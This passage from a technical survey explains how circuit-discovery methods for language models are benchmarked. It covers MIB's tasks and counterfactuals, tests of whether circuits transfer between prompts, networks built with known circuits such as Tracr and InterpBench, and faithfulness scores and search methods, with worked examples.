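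*MIB* concentrates on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Eleven of the 24 combinations in the table pass. *MIB*'s published results also include Llama on IOI, which passes only under the lenient test. Six of these twelve combinations use Llama. It is the only model left for arithmetic and the harder ARC questions, so *MIB*'s conclusions about arithmetic apply to only one network. The Docstring network, at 56%, would not qualify.

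The model should also do well on the counterfactual prompts, since the replacement activations come from them, but it doesn't always. Qwen answers every multiple-choice question correctly when the options are labelled A to D, but only 52% when the labels are random letters. On the easy ARC questions, the same change lowers its accuracy from 73% to 26%. Patching from the random-letter prompts often inserts activations from a run in which the model got the answer wrong.

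Llama seems to use outside knowledge on the multiple-choice questions, although the designers meant the task to require none. It scores 92% on the original questions, but 72% when a prompt changes the stated colour ("salmon meat is yellow") and 70% when it changes the object ("a banana is pink"). When both change and the statement is true again ("a banana is yellow"), Llama scores 96%. The drops amount to ten or eleven questions out of 50, and Qwen shows no such effect.

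### How the counterfactual changes the question

In the IOI prompt above, the answer is Mary, the first person named. *MIB* offers several ways to change this prompt, and each brings out different parts of the network:

| Change | People in the first clause | Giver | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the giver | Mary and John | Mary | John | The answer and its position |
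| Reverse the first clause | John and Mary | John | Mary | The answer's position |
| Do both | John and Mary | Mary | John | The answer |
| Use new names | Anna and Paul | Paul | Anna | The names, including the answer |
| Use a third person as giver | Mary and John | Bob | None | No name occurs twice |

Swapping the giver changes which of the two names the sentence repeats, but keeps both names as candidates. Patching from this prompt therefore finds the components that use the repetition to choose between Mary and John. Patching all of them should reverse the model's preference.

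Replacing the names with new ones has almost the opposite effect. The second person is still the giver, so patching misses any component that registers only this pattern and finds those that carry the names themselves. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about replacing a single name at random, which changes the task from producing the right name to telling it from a random one.

Making a third person the giver removes the repetition without favouring either candidate. A successful patch then removes the preference for Mary without creating one for John. *MIB* uses this counterfactual for its circuit track. For causal variables, it uses the first three changes in the table. These can distinguish a component that carries "Mary" from one that carries "the first person named".

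Researchers sometimes use different counterfactuals for the same task. For Docstring, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* changes only the arguments described below the function, as in the table of tasks. The word "files" is still in the prompt, but the model can no longer work out that it comes next. The ACDC paper and *APP* (2025) also change arguments in the function itself, which removes the correct answer from the prompt. Their circuits should therefore include components that carry the answer's identity, which the narrower change can miss. Differences between two such circuits may come from the counterfactuals rather than the search methods.

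The ARC questions share no common wording, so Mueller and colleagues could not replace single words by rule. Their counterfactuals change only the order or the labels of the options. When only the labels change, the tiger question and its correct answer are the same in both runs, so patching can show how the model attaches a letter to "from its parents" but little about how it arrives at that answer.

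### Circuits found on different prompts

Researchers who find a circuit with one set of prompts often call it the circuit for the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits also work on other versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, then says what one box contains. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list. The IOI variants added a third person, for example, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

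For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit and measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts. They then tested each circuit on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, typically about six percentage points. The comparisons cover GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although not every model was good enough at every task.

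| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the overall result mostly reflects that task.

If a circuit transfers in only one direction between two sets of prompts, that is also weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for them. Rai and colleagues used direct patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 small on "Mary and John … John" prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.87 on those prompts but only 0.54 when the first clause read "John and Mary". A circuit found on the reversed prompts scored 0.94 on them and 0.93 on the originals. This second circuit covered both word orders, so the first may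 just have lacked some connections.

Rai and colleagues base their strongest claim on the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Replacing names with letters in IOI caused such a failure in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, where the name circuit scored 0.73. These are clear losses, but each circuit still reproduced more than half of the model's behaviour on the other type of prompt, so the two mechanisms, if they are distinct, probably share many parts.

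Overlap between circuits was a weak predictor of whether they would transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same data scored 0.58, and random sets of connections scored 0.03.

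They also searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. In Llama, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything, and the circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixture circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of these separate circuits. A circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms and still get a high faithfulness score.

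To address this, Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar connection scores before searching for circuits. In all seven two-way failures, this grouping largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a case in which different circuits appear to do the same thing. They varied only how common the words in the prompt are. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. They used four bands of word frequency and a control that mixes them. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using new words each time, which produced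 75 circuits.

The average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new words, whatever their frequency.

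Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by taking the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one condition. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

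Whole circuits did not always transfer so well. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with common words right, but circuits for common words got only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, although the additional connections again helped other frequency bands almost as much as their own.

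They also copied activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But in most of the models, copying works best at or near the last layer, where the activation may contain little more than the finished answer. The result shows that the answer has the same form in every band, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes the answer in the same way.

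A method that never detected separate mechanisms would give similar results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested their method on a case with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

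The two studies are compatible. Sequence completion, the task in Rai and colleagues' study that most resembles copying, transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. The failures in that study came from changes that may require a different computation, such as asking about the eighth box instead of the first. A word's frequency doesn't change what the model has to do with it. Other work suggests that both situations are common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each IOI prompt and found families of circuits that depend on the template. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

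### What the tasks leave out

All six tasks end after one short answer, so none requires a model to write a paragraph, use a tool or work through a problem in several written steps. Short answers suit the experimental method because the usual score compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong token at one position. *MIB* therefore includes only names that every model treats as a single token. Even a two-digit sum is hard to score this way, because Qwen and Gemma produce the result one digit at a time.

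The largest model in *MIB* has 8 billion weights, and the benchmark covers no images or sound. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text, including a larger one, the 12-billion-weight Gemma-3. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as using a different sample of data. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their combined connections.

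The accuracy threshold also means that *MIB* mostly tests explanations of correct answers. People who study a model's reliability may care more about its mistakes, and a circuit could reproduce nearly all of the correct answers without explaining any of the errors. On IOI prompts like those in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name only about 1% of the time, so an average score would be almost the same whether or not the circuit explained those errors.

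## Networks built to contain a known mechanism

A reference circuit that analysts found by hand can omit an important component. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, patched the components of GPT-2 small one by one on the IOI task. When they replaced the output of the first MLP block, the model's answer was wrong 99.9% of the time. The published circuit, which the ACDC paper treated as correct, does not include that block because the original analysts did not study it. A search method that found the block would therefore score lower when compared with that circuit.

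Networks built to contain a known mechanism avoid this problem. Researchers can write the weights directly or train a network under constraints that make it use a circuit they have chosen.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that other researchers had designed to describe what transformers can compute. An elementwise operation in RASP changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation picks out certain positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

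One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions.

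Tracr first computes every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. It then builds an MLP block or attention head for each operation from a library of hand-designed parts, and places each operation after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, which here has 14: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`.

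The compiled network has two attention blocks and two MLP blocks, in alternation. The program begins with an elementwise step, so the first attention block has nothing to do and adds nothing to the stream. MLP 1 computes `is_x`, attention 2 computes `frac_prevs`, and MLP 2 is idle again. The circuit therefore consists of MLP 1 and attention 2, and the program predicts exactly what patching either of them will do:

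| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, from MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output, from attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output after patching MLP 1 from "aacx" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Patching attention 1, MLP 2, or the connection that carries token positions to attention 2 does not change the output. The program needs all three to run, but their values are the same for any two inputs of equal length.

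RASP programs are slow to write because they express familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar form. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) therefore tried having language models write them. They chose 121 simple algorithms and checked each program on 1,000 inputs, before and after compiling it. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand. A later version got 57 of 101 right (56%), compared with 96% when it could use Python. Most of the programs use about six RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled network has 2.7 million weights.

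Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own labelled dimensions, so an analyst can often follow the algorithm just by reading the activations. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more natural by training a compressed residual stream. The x-counting network worked as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training had changed the mechanism,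 so the program no longer described the network exactly.

### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

InterpBench, the collection that Gupta and colleagues released, uses a training method that keeps checking the mechanism. They start from a program and decide which component of a new transformer should carry each of its variables. They then train the transformer from scratch on pairs of inputs, b and s, with three penalties:

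| Penalty | What they patch from s into the run on b | Output they train towards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Nothing | The correct answer for b |
| Interchange | The components assigned to one program variable | The program's output on b when that variable has its value from s |
| Strictness | A component outside the circuit | The correct answer for b |

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues had introduced earlier, uses only the behaviour and interchange penalties. In the x-counting example, with b = "xacx" and s = "aacx", it would train the network to output 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 after the patch, as the compiled network does.

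Interchange intervention training never tests the components outside the circuit, and these can end up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute 3x + 2. Suppose it adds the outputs of three units, which compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and only the first unit belongs to the intended circuit. For x = 1, the units give 5, 1 and −1, and the sum is 5. Patching the first unit from x = 4 raises the sum to 14, exactly as the program predicts. But patching only the second unit from x = 4 raises it to 8, although that unit should not affect the output. The strictness penalty would raise the training loss for this change.

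InterpBench contains 86 networks. GPT-4 helped write the programs for 26 of them, and 59 use programs from TracrBench. The networks perform tasks such as removing repeated tokens, spotting spam keywords, finding prime numbers and swapping neighbouring numbers. Many of the tasks, such as squaring every number, treat each position separately. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise steps, so the circuit for such a task may be a single MLP block, which leaves little to search for.

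The last network performs IOI with a simplified, three-step version of the circuit from GPT-2 small. One step detects the repeated name, and the other two serve the same functions as the S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The network has six layers with four attention heads each, and each step corresponds to a whole layer.

### Whether the circuit survives training

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 of the program-based networks in detail, after training them until both kinds of patch gave the intended result on every validation example. In 11 of the 16, patching any component of the circuit changed the answer essentially every time. Patching a component outside the circuit changed it at most 9% of the time, and in most cases never. Without the strictness penalty, some components outside the circuit had large effects, so the penalty works as intended.

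The networks did worse when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once. If the circuit alone determined the output, accuracy should have stayed close to 100%. On the 14 tasks with discrete answers, it ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 53% and 0%.

The network that scored 0% performs the x-counting task, where an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the original. The correct values all lie between 0 and 1, yet only 28.9% of the answers passed even with a tolerance of 0.1. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components together can push any network into an unfamiliar state. But strict training is supposed to make the components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, so replacing them with their averages should change nothing. Some of these components must therefore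 still vary. The intended circuit is clearly the main mechanism in most of the networks, but in several it does not explain everything.

One possible cause is that the strictness penalty tested only one outside component at a time, so one could compensate when another was patched. For the 69 program-based networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues patched a random half of the outside components at once to discourage this.

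The trained networks are much more natural than compiled ones. For the x-counting task, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of an ordinarily trained network, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the strictly trained one 0.16. They also ran ACDC on networks of each kind, ablated the components it rejected and recorded the accuracy at different settings. Across five tasks, the accuracies for strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. Without the strictness penalty, the correlation was 0.86. This may be a sign of a trade-off between how natural a network is and how certain its mechanism is, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a firm claim.

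### Scoring a search against the known circuit

Most search methods score each connection's importance. With a known circuit, researchers can check whether the true connections score higher than the others. They usually summarise this as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true connections included against the share of false ones included as the cut-off score falls. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true connection outscores a randomly chosen false one.

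Suppose a method gives these scores to five connections in the x-counting network:

| Connection | In the circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP 1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Attention 1 to output | No | 0.6 |
| MLP 1 to attention 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Input to output | No | 0.2 |
| MLP 2 to output | No | 0.1 |

Two true and three false connections make six true-false pairs. The true connection has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0.5, and a fully reversed one scores 0.

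A high AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is a small part of the network, as it usually is. For example, if 10 connections belong to the circuit and 1,000 do not, a method could rank 50 connections from outside the circuit first, then the 10 in the circuit, then the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.95, even though its top 50 choices are all wrong.

Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which patches connections one by one, did best overall. The table shows how often it would beat each rival if one drew a result for each method at random, counting ties as half:

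| Rival method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a network can be removed. The ACDC paper found no clear difference between it and ACDC on circuits that analysts had found by hand, so networks built with known circuits helped settle the comparison, at least for the version of subnetwork probing that removes whole components. The top three methods remain close. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.10 from 16 networks shows only that they could not detect a difference.

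EAP's poor result may come from the way Gupta and colleagues built the networks. EAP relies on gradients, and they found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect on both intervention tests.

*MIB* offers a second comparison. Mueller and colleagues followed the InterpBench approach to train their own network with a known IOI circuit, and reported these AUROCs:

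| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, with three kinds of ablation | 0.73–0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which connections to keep | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, which uses no interventions | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

EAP does about as well as its refinements here, unlike in the InterpBench comparison. These figures come from a single network, and the random scores differed from their expected value by 0.06, so the ranking of methods that scored between 0.71 and 0.81 may mean little.

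Surprisingly, exact patching scored only 0.28, while EAP, which estimates what exact patching measures, scored above 0.7. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

Neither reason explains the result well. Too few examples would make the scores noisier and move the AUROC towards 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.28 means false connections usually outranked true ones. EAP also treats connections separately, yet it did not have this problem. Mueller and colleagues themselves note that uniform gradient sampling, which considers many connections at once, did not come first. Until someone finds the cause, the figure is weak evidence against exact patching, which gave the best results for IOI on GPT-2 small.

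### Testing the tests on simulated systems

Researchers can also use known mechanisms to test whether correct explanations get good scores. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with known explanations. They include a gas of simulated particles, which the gas laws describe, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 microprocessor and a Tracr transformer that ranks numbers. Each has a detailed simulation, a simpler explanation, and a map that translates the states of one into the other. Méloux and colleagues also made invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the map.

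They tested more than thirty scores on these pairs. A good score should give an error of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores that compare only outputs often gave low errors for invalid explanations, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Several scores based on information or on sensitivity to inputs gave large errors for valid explanations. Scores based on interventions in both the system and the explanation were best at separating valid from invalid explanations.

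Six small test cases revealed differences among these causal scores. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The invalid explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which takes the replacement value for m from a second input, does not detect the error. If the second input is x = 6, the system receives m = 12 and the explanation receives m = 18, and both output 15. Setting m to 12 in both reveals the error, because the system outputs 15 and the explanation outputs 11.

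Whether this counts as a failure of IIA depends on what the explanation claims. The invalid version could be the correct mechanism with m in different units, since a neural network's variables have no standard units. This version is wrong only because the map in this test fixes the value of m.

IIA detected the invalid explanation in two of the six cases. One of its misses is puzzling because m affects the output in the system but not in the explanation, so swapping m should make their outputs disagree. Méloux and colleagues may have applied IIA without swapping m.

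Another case shows why a score must also test the parts that an explanation leaves out. The output should equal m, but the system also turns it on whenever two ignored variables, a and b, differ. They never differ in normal operation, so the error appears only when an intervention makes them differ. This resembles the gap that strict training closes in InterpBench. Méloux and colleagues propose a score called the causal abstraction error (CAE), which applies random interventions to the system, applies the corresponding ones to the explanation, and averages the difference in their outputs. CAE detected all six errors. Some of its interventions change the ignored variables, and a version without those interventions missed this error and another in which an ignored resource affects the number of prey.

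Méloux and colleagues designed both the score and the test cases, and only two of the ten main systems have any ignored variables. The evidence that testing those variables helps therefore comes mostly from a few examples built to show it. The logic is still sound, because a test can't find the effect of a variable it never changes.

They also measured how many interventions it takes to expose an occasional error. In Tracr networks that rank between 2 and 15 numbers, an invalid explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the error is rarer in longer lists. By the same reasoning, an explanation that fails on one input in 1,000 would need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

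### How far the results carry over

All of these networks are small, and each performs one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. A method could succeed on every network in InterpBench because their circuits consist of a few separate steps in separate components, and then fail on a model organised differently.

Defenders of built networks accept this but argue that a method's failure on such a network is still informative. Thurnherr and Scheurer reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. They recommend using compiled networks to test methods but not to develop them, since a method could come to depend on the networks' unusual weights. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go further, saying that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in InterpBench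 will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

That conclusion holds only if built networks are easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. The tiny gradients in InterpBench may be an example, because they would handicap EAP and other networks need not have them. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because, they said, such small networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

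A failure on a built network is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method. The case against the method is much stronger if it also fails on networks built in a different way. EAP did not fail again when Mueller and colleagues trained their own network. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits into each network, which would make the tests more like the conditions inside a language model while the correct answer is still known.

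## How circuits are scored, and which methods score best

On ordinary language models, researchers can't compute an AUROC because they don't know the true circuit, so they rely on faithfulness.

### The faithfulness ratio

Mueller and colleagues express faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour. *MIB* uses the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer, usually the answer to the counterfactual prompt. N is the full network, and C is the network when the circuit runs normally and every other component takes its counterfactual value. In the empty circuit, ∅, every component takes its counterfactual value.

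Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full network, −2 in the empty circuit and 2.5 in the proposed circuit. Ablating everything lowers the difference by 4 − (−2) = 6, and the circuit restores 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5 of that, so f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. The empty circuit's logit difference is negative because a network with only counterfactual activations gives the counterfactual answer a higher logit.

A useless circuit therefore scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The ratio can also exceed 1, because some components lower the score of the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may favour that answer more strongly than the network does. If such a circuit had a logit difference of 7, f would be 9/6 = 1.5. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the correct answer's score while studying IOI in GPT-2 small.

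Some definitions rule this out. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the probabilities that the circuit and the network give to every possible next token. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Faithfulness is 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence for the empty circuit, so a circuit that is more confident than the network scores below 1.

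### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also asked whether their IOI circuit of 26 heads was complete and minimal. They tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full network, then comparing how the two behaved. A complete circuit should still behave like the full network, whichever heads are removed.

For example, suppose head A normally produces the answer and head B takes over only when A fails. A circuit that contains only A is faithful but incomplete, because if one removes A from both the circuit and the network, only the network still answers correctly, through B.

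A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous heads. For every head, there must be some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing this head has an effect. The condition is worded this way to allow for backup heads. If head B is a backup for head A, removing B has no effect until A is gone, but B still belongs in the circuit.

Both tests are hard to automate. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could check only some of them. Mueller and colleagues consider completeness impossible to compute in practice unless the true circuit is known. Some researchers ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, but ablating only part of the true circuit may have the same effect. *MIB* has no completeness score for ordinary models, and it covers minimality by giving higher scores to methods that reach high faithfulness with few connections.

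### One score for many circuit sizes

An analyst using importance scores still has to decide how many connections to keep, and any method reaches a faithfulness (f) of 1 if the analyst keeps them all. It is therefore unclear whether a circuit with f = 0.90 and 5% of the connections is better than one with f = 0.95 and 10%.

The circuit size used in a comparison can also determine which method scores best. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on their word-copying task, giving both methods' circuits the number of connections that ACDC had selected. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed many more connections to do as well, so the methods could have looked equal at a larger size.

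To avoid choosing a single circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. They plot faithfulness, f, against the share of connections, k, and compute two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk, and zero is best.

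With only three sizes, the calculation might look like this:

| Share of connections | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends:

CPR = 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.1)/2 + 0.5 × (1.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.340 + 0.525 = 0.865

CMD = 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.1)/2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125

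The middle circuit overshoots the network by 0.1, which improves the CPR and worsens the CMD.

The same arithmetic explains the scores of random circuits. Suppose a random circuit restores nothing at any size up to 50%. At 100% it is the full network, so f = 1. The last interval contributes 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25 to the CPR, and the CMD is about 0.75. The random circuits in *MIB* score close to this, with CPRs of 0.25–0.32 and CMDs of 0.68–0.75. Circuits that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0. If they restored nothing at 0.5% of the connections and everything from 1% onwards, the CMD would be 0.0065, which rounds to 0.01.

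Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers have different aims. CPR is for finding the parts that help a model answer correctly, and CMD is for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer. The choice of score affects which connections go into the circuit. If three connections have scores of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.4, a two-connection circuit for CPR contains those with the highest values, 0.9 and 0.4, while one for CMD contains those with the largest magnitudes, 0.9 and −0.7. A method's CPR and CMD scores therefore usually describe different circuits.

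### Counting connections fairly

Some methods select connections, while others select whole components or single neurons, by which *MIB* means individual dimensions of a component's output. To compare their sizes, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over every connection in the circuit, from a component u to a component v. N_u is the set of neurons in u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Each connection adds the share of u's neurons that the circuit includes. A component in GPT-2 small has 768 output neurons. If it has ten outgoing connections, including the whole component adds 10 to the sum, including half of its neurons adds 5, and including one neuron adds 10/768, or about 0.013. Dividing the total by the number of connections in the network gives the share k.

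This makes it hard to fit whole components into small circuits. Khadka describes GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output) and about 32,000 connections. A head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so one head can send three connections to another. A head in the first layer has 396 connections to later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. These 409 connections are about 1.3% of the total, so even one such head is too large for the four smallest circuits in *MIB*.

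### How the search methods work

*Exact patching* applies activation patching to each connection separately and records the change in m. This measures each effect correctly, but only while every other connection is intact.

Ranking components by effects measured in the usual way can mislead when backup heads compensate for the main ones. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found an effect of 0.14 for the main name-mover heads and 0.74 for their backups, which would rank the backups first. They then repeated the measurement while holding various sets of later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating. The effect of the main heads rose to 1.16, and that of the backups fell to 0.60.

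*ACDC* also patches connections one by one, but it discards any that barely change m and runs later tests on the network without them. It returns one circuit for each tolerance the analyst sets, so producing the range of sizes that *MIB* requires would take several searches. *MIB* did not include ACDC among its baselines.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the result of every patch from one gradient calculation. For a connection from u to v, the estimate is

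(a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are u's output on the original and counterfactual prompts. The gradient ∂m/∂a_v shows how fast m changes as v's input changes. EAP assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the counterfactual value.

That assumption fails when the effect of an activation levels off. Suppose m = 2a until a reaches 2.5, after which m stays at 5. If a is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers m from 5 to 0. But the gradient of m at a = 5 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of (5 − 0) × 0 = 0.

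*EAP-IG*, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. At the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the estimate is 5 × 0.8 = 4, much closer to the true effect of 5. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other and lets the network compute all later activations. The other, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates separately at every layer.

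*Learned masks* give each connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. The connection carries its normal signal at 1, the ablated signal at 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to keep the network's output close to the original while using as few connections as possible. *MIB* tests uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns the probability θ that a connection belongs in the circuit. During training, it gives the connection a partial weight with probability θ(1 − θ) and otherwise keeps or ablates it fully. The weight is therefore partial a quarter of the time when θ is 0.5, and almost never as θ approaches 0 or 1.

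*Information flow routes* rate a connection from u to v by how much of v's input resembles u's output, without any intervention. Suppose v receives (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 1) from another. The absolute values in v's input add up to 4. Subtracting the first component's output leaves 1, so that component accounts for 3 of the 4 and its importance score is 0.75. Subtracting the second's leaves 3, so its score is 0.25. Because the method uses no counterfactual, a large signal gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with the task.

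The costs differ enormously. The table assumes five interpolation steps, as in *MIB*:

| Method | Runs per prompt pair, GPT-2 small | Runs per prompt pair, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | About 32,000 | About 1.6 million |
| ACDC, per search | Up to 32,000 | Up to 1.6 million |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG-inputs | About 5 forward and backward | About 5 forward and backward |
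| EAP-IG-activations | About 60 forward and backward | About 160 forward and backward |
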